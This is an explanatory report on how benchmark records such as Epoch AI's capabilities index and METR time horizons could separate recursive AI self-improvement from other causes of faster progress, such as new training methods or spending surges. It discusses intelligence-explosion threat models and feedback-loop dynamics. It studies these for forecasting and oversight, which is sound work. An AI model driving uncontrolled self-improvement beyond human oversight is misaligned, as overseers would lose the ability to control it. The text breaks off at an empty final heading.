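# Telling recursive self-improvement from other causes of faster AI progress in benchmark records

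## What the capability records measure and what counts as acceleration

Researchers track AI progress by testing each new model and placing the results on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of tests, called benchmarks, into one number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete. Scores have lately risen faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score had climbed 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This training uses large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through long chains of thought before answering.

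AI progress may be speeding up because AI systems now help to build their successors. A new training method or heavier spending on chips and staff could also raise the pace, and a change in the tests could make steady progress look faster. A new method eventually yields most of its gains and money eventually runs short, but AI that speeds up AI research might keep raising the pace with little further outside help.

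### Self-improvement, automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) here means that AI systems contribute to AI research so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology, while others reserve it for technologies that have fully automated their own improvement.

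Full automation of research is a narrower condition, in which AI does all the work without human researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration is a separate condition and means that capability growth keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

Full automation of research and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. A company could replace every researcher with AI agents and still see progress slow down if each new improvement took far more work to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns, or a shortage of something like computing power for experiments, could prevent it. Self-sustaining acceleration requires only that the amount of human labour stays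 constant, so people could still be doing part of the research. Coding tools that save researchers a few hours a week already count as RSI in the broad sense, but they needn't lead to full automation or self-sustaining acceleration.

### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. GPT-2, a model from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's o3 would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, which means the top scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

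To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each AI model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a discrimination, α, also called its slope. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α sets how steeply scores climb around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has an α of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has an α of 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should gain about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, so raw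 percentages are a poor guide to the speed of progress.

Models scored on both old and new tests link the two. GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, got 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 7% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5, a year later, got 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. With enough overlaps, a computer can solve for every ability, difficulty and slope at once, which puts GPT-5 on the same scale as a 2023 model tested only on the easy benchmarks. But scores near 0% or 100% carry little information, so a pair like 91% and 7% links the tests only weakly, and the index needs many such pairs.

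Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), so any regular trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

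The equation determines only relative positions. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the zero and unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, absolute values are meaningless, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. Old scores also change when Epoch AI adds results or revises its method. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 138.0 in an earlier edition and 139.7 in September 2026.

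Item response theory normally works question by question. Ho and colleagues simplified this by using each benchmark's average score, because the detailed results are often unavailable. Their index therefore depends to some degree on how test-makers package their questions. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

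Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, that includes its unreleased models. A third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes it as a copy of Epoch AI's code, extended to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The internal and public data overlap little, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

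### How METR fits a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes three seconds. Another, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure.

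For each model they fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI, t is the task's length and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from a higher point on the same curve and is four to six times shorter. The resemblance to the ECI is close, with log h in the place of ability and log t in the place of difficulty. But here the difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the models' own results, and the slope belongs to the model instead of the test.

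A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has even odds on every two-hour task, or that it works for two hours.

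Horizon estimates for individual models are rough, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Some of the error is common to all models. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's estimate.

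### Level, slope and curvature

On the ECI, a straight line means the best model's score rises by the same number of points each year. Under the formula, each ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success (its benchmark score divided by the shortfall from 100%) by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever the model starts.

Time horizons usually appear on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025. A straight line on this axis roughly corresponds to a straight line in ECI scores, since a gain of five ECI points went with about one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

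Departures from a straight line come in several forms. The following scores are invented.

| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 10, 10, 20, 10 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 10, 10, 20, 20 |
| Upward curvature | 100 | 110 | 123 | 139 | 158 | 10, 13, 16, 19 |

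Level is the score at a given date, slope is the gain per year, and curvature is the change in that gain from one year to the next. A level shift might add ten points once, after which the old pace resumes. A slope change lasts; if the pace doubles, for example, the slope ratio (the new pace divided by the old) is 2. With upward curvature, the pace keeps increasing. On a logarithmic axis, upward curvature means superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Only a slope increase and upward curvature count as lasting acceleration.

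The level shift, the slope change and the curved series are easy to confuse in a short record. The first two are identical until year 4. The curved series stays within three points of the slope change, and real scores are uncertain by about that much. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159 to 166.

### Whether the scales have real units

All of this assumes that ten points mean the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top, which the test results cannot show. The results determine the order of the models fairly well, but the spacing between them depends on the choice of a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit about as well and space the models differently.

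Time horizons do have a natural unit, the hour, but whether they show acceleration still depends on how gains are counted. If horizons were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours in successive years, the yearly gain in hours would keep growing, while the rate of doubling would stay constant at once a year. It is unclear which count better reflects ability, because people may need a hundred times longer for a problem that is only moderately harder.

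This objection weakens some findings more than others. Suppose true ability is a smooth stretching of the measured score. Stretching can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, or the reverse, so curvature alone is weak evidence of acceleration. But it cannot create or remove a sudden change in slope. The score is the same just before and just after the change, so stretching multiplies both slopes by the same factor and preserves their ratio. It cannot create or remove jumps in the score either. Comparisons between slopes measured years apart are less reliable, because the scores may differ and stretching can then multiply each slope by a different factor.

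The argument also fails if what the scale measures changes partway through, which may be true of both scales. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If newer benchmarks lean that way more than older ones, the index gives more weight to the strengths of reasoning models at about the time those models arrive.

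In METR's data, Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates at the boundary between single-step tasks of under a minute and longer tasks. Long tasks require many steps, so small differences in per-step reliability add up to large differences in success. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row 35% of the time; at 95% per step, it completes them 60% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like acceleration once longer tasks dominate the measurement.

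If two indices share an artefact of this kind, their agreement confirms little. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates track the logarithm of the time horizon well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), but a common distortion could produce the same result. Both indices have partial safeguards. The ECI's slope parameter corrects for benchmarks that separate models unusually sharply, provided that enough models overlap and the benchmarks follow logistic curves. Kwa and colleagues dropped the shortest tasks and found that the 2023–2025 trend on the remaining tasks agreed with the trend since 2019.

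The best reply to the objection is that scores relate steadily to something outside the tests. Ho and colleagues took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the algorithms and data stay the same, so differences in ability should come from training compute. They fitted

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the ability gained from a given multiple of compute, and b captures the quality of the algorithms. Ability appeared to grow in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, even though the ability estimates had used no information about compute. If the relation holds generally, an ECI point stands for a fixed multiple of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability). A straight line on the ECI then means exponential growth in effective compute. That is a sensible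 unit for the question of RSI, since AI that speeds up research should raise algorithmic efficiency.

The relation is only roughly steady. The estimates of k were 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, which is equivalent to a 16-fold increase in compute if k is 0.20 and a 98-fold increase if k is 0.12. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to discard it. If k does shrink as models improve, equal gains in points require ever larger multiples of effective compute, and a straight line on the ECI would hide an acceleration in effective compute. The Llama models score only from about 96 to 129 on Epoch AI's September 2026 scale, while the best score had reached 162 by June 2026, so the link to compute is an extrapolation for recent models.

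## The growth curve that a research feedback loop produces

AI that speeds up AI research should raise algorithmic efficiency faster than human researchers would alone, and ECI scores should then climb faster too. The size and shape of the effect depend on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues derive this from an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

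### From research to better models and back

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, Jones's equation gives the rate of discovery, meaning the amount by which A rises in a given time:

rate of discovery = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Both exponents are elasticities. A 1% increase in research labour raises the rate of discovery by λ%, and λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. A 1% increase in A changes the rate of discovery by (1 − β)%, and β is larger the harder new ideas become to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, 1 − β has been well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research.

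AI adds another path from A to new discoveries. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities, C, and more capable AI finds more improvements to the algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it, and Cunningham and colleagues add it to the direct effect:

total elasticity = (A → discovery) + (A → C) × (C → discovery)

For example, suppose a 1% rise in A raises C by 2%, and each 1% rise in C brings 0.2% more discoveries. The loop then contributes 0.4. If the direct elasticity is 0.2, the total is 0.6.

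Acceleration is self-sustaining when the total exceeds 1 with outside inputs fixed. The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage of what already exists. If A doubles, the rate of discovery has to double as well just to keep the percentage growth rate where it was. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(total elasticity − 1), and there are three regimes:

- Below 1, growth fades. At a total elasticity of 0.6, a tenfold rise in A cuts the growth rate to 40% of its starting value.
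- At exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- Above 1, growth accelerates. At 1.2, a tenfold rise in A lifts the growth rate by 58%.

The full model of Cunningham and colleagues also has slower loops, in which better AI earns more revenue and pays for more compute.

### A loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself

The feedback loop can still matter when the total elasticity is below 1. Growth then fades only if the outside inputs stop growing, and they have been growing fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that AI laboratories have increased their headcount about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

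When research labour grows steadily, Jones's equation settles at a constant growth rate:

growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of labour / (1 − total elasticity)

If λ is 1 and the direct elasticity is 0.2, A triples every year when staff grows 2.4-fold a year and AI doesn't help. Adding a loop of strength 0.4 lowers the denominator from 0.8 to 0.4, which doubles the growth rate, so A eventually rises ninefold every year. The loop is far below the threshold, and growth would fade if hiring stopped, but the loop still produces a lasting slope change with a slope ratio of 2.

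Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more total work, provided the amount of work done per month grows even faster. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reported more than five times as many saved changes in September 2026 as a year earlier. Sunehag therefore reserves the term recursive self-improvement for successors that can make comparable further improvements with less work, a stricter use than this report's.

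A model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the boost that an AI improvement could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that remains after testing and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. With constant elasticities, R equals the loop's contribution divided by one minus the direct elasticity, so the condition is the same as the one above. The loop that contributes 0.4 has an R of 0.5.

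Burtsev's simulations use an invented capability scale from 0 to 1. Without feedback, the simulated system takes 24 years to reach 0.5 and 96 years to reach 0.8. Even weak feedback, with R always below 1 so that the loop never becomes self-amplifying, cuts these times to about 21 and 74 years. Somewhat stronger feedback, which pushes R slightly above 1 for a while, cuts them to 13 and 25 years. These times are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

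### How little the curve bends at first

Suppose that A is tripling every year at the start, that the total elasticity is 1.2 (a direct effect of 0.2 and a loop worth 1.0), and that all outside inputs stay fixed. If A starts at 1, its growth rate at any moment is ln 3 × A^0.2, and the solution is

A = 1 / (1 − 0.22t)^5

where t is the time in years. The bracket reaches zero after about 4.5 years, at which point A becomes infinite. In this idealised model, then, a total elasticity only slightly above the threshold is enough for an explosion within five years.

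To express this growth in benchmark scores, we convert A into ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 points, so if A triples every year, the score rises by 7.1 points a year. The table compares this steady growth with the self-sustaining loop and with the weaker loop described earlier, where staff numbers keep growing. Training compute is fixed in every column.

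| Years from start | Steady tripling | Self-sustaining loop (elasticity 1.2, fixed staff) | Weaker loop (elasticity 0.6, growing staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 32.7 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 68.6 | 46.3 |

*ECI points gained since the start.*

After one year, the self-sustaining loop is only about 0.9 points ahead of the plain exponential, which is well inside the uncertainty of a single model's score. After two years it is 4.5 points ahead, but measuring even that gap requires knowing what the score would have been without the loop. The true curve stays within 1.4 points of a straight line drawn between the first and last scores of those two years.

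In the last column, the loop that cannot sustain itself is ahead of the one that can for the first two years, and falls behind only in the third. Until then, an observer judging by the scores alone would draw the wrong conclusion, and would need to know how fast staff and other inputs were growing to tell the two apart. Burtsev reaches the same view by arguing that growth changes smoothly as the reproduction number R passes 1, so a newly self-amplifying process looks like ordinary acceleration.

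### The delay between one model and the next

So far, we have assumed that every improvement in A helps researchers immediately. In practice, a company has to deploy a new model internally. Its staff and agents then use the model to find a better method, test the method on small training runs, and check that it still works at a larger scale. The company then has to train the next model with that method and evaluate the model before researchers can use it.

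*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that the largest training runs alone can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait for a better model by improving an existing one after its main training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. It varies with the kind of improvement. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Better methods for a model's main training take months to produce gains, and a new technology for making chips could take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower loops also produce improvements.

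A delay before each gain in capability reaches researchers makes the early signal even smaller. Burtsev uses half a year as a plausible value. In the example with a total elasticity of 1.2, if A had already been tripling yearly, a half-year delay reduces the lead over the plain exponential from 0.9 to 0.7 points at one year and from 4.5 to 2.7 points at two years.

More staff and compute can't fully compensate for the delay. In Burtsev's model, a small extra gain can grow no faster than ln R divided by the delay. The self-sustaining loop in the example has an R of 1.25, so with a half-year delay an extra gain takes at least 19 months to double.

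The delay also removes the infinite value at 4.5 years. If each round of the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that A can reach infinity by a particular date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first round took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But training runs and experiments can't become arbitrarily short. Ord concludes that a strong loop should normally produce superexponential growth that doesn't reach infinity by any date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

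Ord sketches a likely course in which progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until capabilities approach some ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, this path would be two straight stretches joined by a bend before it nears the ceiling. A slope change could therefore come from a research loop or from causes outside it.

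If a model speeds up research and the gains come through its successor's main training, the delay means they should appear in the scores months after the developer starts using the model internally. A jump in the same month would have to come through a faster route, such as better post-training, or from a different cause.

### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Elasticities can fall as A rises, so a loop above the threshold today may not stay there. The most general reason is that researchers use up the easy improvements. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data, a gain that developers can make only once.

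Chan and colleagues compare this effect with the growth of an AI workforce under full automation. If AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the effective number of researchers, and the loop adds λ to the total elasticity, making it 1 − β + λ. This exceeds 1 when r = λ/β is greater than 1. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, in which r ranges from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, for a total elasticity of 1.39. Chan and colleagues assume that A first takes 4.5 months to double. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

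That calculation rests on uncertain numbers. The 90% intervals for two of the three estimates of r extend below 1. A λ of 1.40 means that researchers make one another more productive, whereas Jones's model usually caps λ at 1. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may include gains that came from more compute rather than from research. But they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including those would raise r.

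Compute for experiments may be a tighter limit. A company with millions of AI researchers still has to test their ideas on a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and the ordinary threshold applies. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however much AI labour is added. Acceleration would then continue only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

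They tried to estimate this elasticity from how the mix of compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with the relative prices of the two between 2014 and 2024. Counting compute in raw operations gave an estimate of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Counting it in experiments close to the size of the largest models gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and would prevent one. The second estimate relies on a rough assumption that every firm spent one-third as much compute on research as on training, in every year. The study has only 27 observations, and it mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models.

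A shortage of training compute could also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would bring no benefit until developers had enough compute to exploit it, and if AI invented many such algorithms, developers would soon be unable to use new ones. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they or their AI systems could look for methods that suit smaller runs instead.

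### Work that AI cannot do or cannot divide

Human tasks can hold back a loop even if AI does most of the research. Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only does more work per unit of compute, the remaining human tasks take up a growing share of the time. If it only learns new tasks, the same number of AI researchers, running on a fixed stock of chips, has to cover more work.

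For each of these, Tadepalli uses data on recent AI progress to calculate a return that must exceed 1. The return is 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The figure also doesn't account for any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

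The number of AI researchers can also grow faster than their usefulness. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the greatest possible speed-up when part of a job has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

where s is the sequential share and n is the number of workers. If 10% of research has to happen in sequence, 10,000 agents make it just under ten times faster, and another 10,000 add almost nothing.

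A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that current agents meet diminishing returns early. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence of what newer agents could do across a whole company.

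### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when the unassisted parts become the limit. They give a simple case in which training needs two processes whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes need equal resources at first and AI improves only the second. If AI makes that process ten times more efficient, the total resources needed fall from 1 to 0.55. A hundredfold improvement brings the total to 0.505. The total can never fall below 0.5, so overall efficiency can at most double, even if progress on the second process is accelerating.

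Low ceilings on improvement have a similar effect. Some of the low-level code that runs on AI chips might already use 50% of what the hardware can do, in which case perfect code would only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take expensive experiments to test.

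Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI, the same lead that the self-sustaining loop built up in two years. A spurt that doubled efficiency over two years could therefore match the early part of an explosion and then stop, leaving only a level shift in the record.

There could also be a series of spurts with slower periods between them. In Burtsev's model, R falls as researchers exhaust the opportunities of a particular approach, and the loop stops amplifying itself once R drops below 1. A major new idea can create new opportunities and raise R above 1 again.

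### The case that losses dominate

*Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay by AI researcher Nathan Lambert, accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors but argues that friction will prevent a fast takeoff. Lambert expects AI to automate much of the engineering and many small experiments, but he thinks the best researchers succeed by making many ideas work together, a different skill from improving one measurable score. A method can lower a model's error on a test without making the model more useful. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model elsewhere.

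Supervision is another source of loss. Lambert points out that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone can for 300. Similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. And company leaders are unlikely to let an AI system decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

A loop might be weak for these reasons, but it might still reach the threshold. Some of the losses depend on people directing the work, and that may be changing. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% in August. If AI systems learn to choose and coordinate projects, the limit on how many agents one person can manage will matter less, but compute for experiments would still be scarce.

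Lambert also expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. This is hard to test without naming a scale, because a straight line on the ECI already corresponds to roughly exponential growth in effective compute. Friction could keep the ECI rising at its old slope or let it settle at a steeper one, and the ECI would follow a straight line in either case.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But in their joint paper, a rough calibration based on reports of how much AI helps researchers puts the loop below the self-sustaining threshold so far, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

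## What a new training method or an investment surge would produce instead

In its first two years, a research feedback loop might only make benchmark scores rise somewhat faster. A better training method, heavier spending or training aimed at the tests could do the same. The effects of these causes differ more in what happens later, and in which companies and skills improve faster.

### A new method and the spending that follows it

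The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new algorithm, since OpenAI did not use much more training compute. The best ECI score rose at once from 130.0 to 136.6. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, so they would have taken more than a year to improve that much.

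A discovery like this gives only a level shift by itself. A plausible explanation for the steeper slope that followed is that companies had spent very little on reasoning training and could increase that spending quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 only four months later. By comparison, the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reasoning training was enough for huge gains.

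Such growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up much of the total training budget. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage used about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶. If reasoning compute started at R1's level and grew tenfold every four months, it would match the largest runs in about 11 months and could then grow only as fast as total compute.

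OpenAI's charts suggest that scores rise with the logarithm of reasoning compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Reasoning compute goes through three tenfold increases a year before the catch-up and only 0.6 a year afterwards, so progress from this source slows to a fifth of its former rate. If this source accounts for the whole difference between the 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 and the earlier 6, the extra 8 points would shrink to 1.6, and the total would fall to about 7.6 points a year.

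The gains made in the meantime would remain. METR's time horizons were doubling every seven months on the long-run trend and about every four months on the faster recent one. Two years at the faster pace would give 6 doublings instead of 3.4, leaving horizons about six times longer than on the old trend, a gain equal to 18 months of progress at the old pace. A long record would show the episode as a level shift, although a record ending halfway through it would show a slope change.

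### How the forecast of a slowdown has fared

Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that the slowdown could come within about a year. Forecasters who made a similar argument in early 2026 expected the seven-month doubling time to return by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

The slowdown has not appeared so far, though the forecast for 2027 remains open. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 (September 2024 to August 2025) and 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 (August 2025 to June 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the trend on some capabilities as still exponential.

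*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes a related prediction with more precise dates. Its model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Each curve starts out exponential and later flattens, but the product continues to look roughly exponential if new methods keep arriving as old ones run out. A fit to 15 leading AI models in METR's data put the midpoint of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so further gains in reasoning after that date could raise time horizons by less than a factor of two. The curve's slope on a logarithmic axis has also halved by then, but no such slowing is visible in the ECI.

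The same paper fits a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025, and that curve has clearly failed. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 14 hours. Ge and colleagues meant their curves to show how many shapes fit the data, not to serve as firm forecasts.

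The lack of a slowdown is evidence against a short catch-up as the only cause, but a longer one is still possible. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every year instead of every four months, closing the same gap would take more than five years. The scores alone don't show whether the catch-up was longer, another new method took over as reasoning training slowed, or AI began to speed up the research.

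The start of the episode is also in some doubt. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the ECI's acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, five months before o1's release. Epoch AI also notes that "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing while a model answers. Some of these may have begun before o1 was released.

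A new method also spreads, because companies copy each other's published results and hire each other's staff. The same acceleration should therefore reach each company, though at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could be the same one OpenAI had in 2024.

### Faster growth in compute, staff or data

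More training compute raises scores as soon as a company releases the model trained with it. A one-time increase in compute only shifts the level of scores, so a lasting change in slope requires a lasting increase in compute's growth rate. If multiplying effective compute by 2.72 adds 6.5 ECI points, adding 8 points a year to the slope takes an extra factor of 3.4 every year, so compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year instead of fourfold. After two years, training runs would be nearly 12 times larger than on the old trend. An increase that large should be visible in chip purchases and electricity use, even if companies kept the details secret.

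Some inputs, such as the length of training runs, cannot keep growing for long. Epoch AI found that leading models' training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training for more than about nine months is probably not worthwhile, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. The trend should reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, a fourfold yearly increase in compute would become 2.9-fold, and the ECI would rise by about two fewer points a year.

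Research inputs work more gradually, because they raise scores through better algorithms. In the earlier example, staff grows 2.4-fold a year, AI gives no help and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If the company doubled the logarithmic growth rate of its staff, so that staff grew 5.8-fold a year, the growth rate of efficiency would eventually double too, but it would be only 41% higher after six months, 71% after one year and 94% after two. On a chart of scores, the line would bend upward for about two years and then straighten. A research feedback loop too weak to sustain itself would produce much the same curve.

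Research compute is harder to observe than training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. A company could run many more experiments without training an unusually large model, and outsiders who tracked only model size would miss the increase. There is hardly any public information about spending on data.

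### One very large training run

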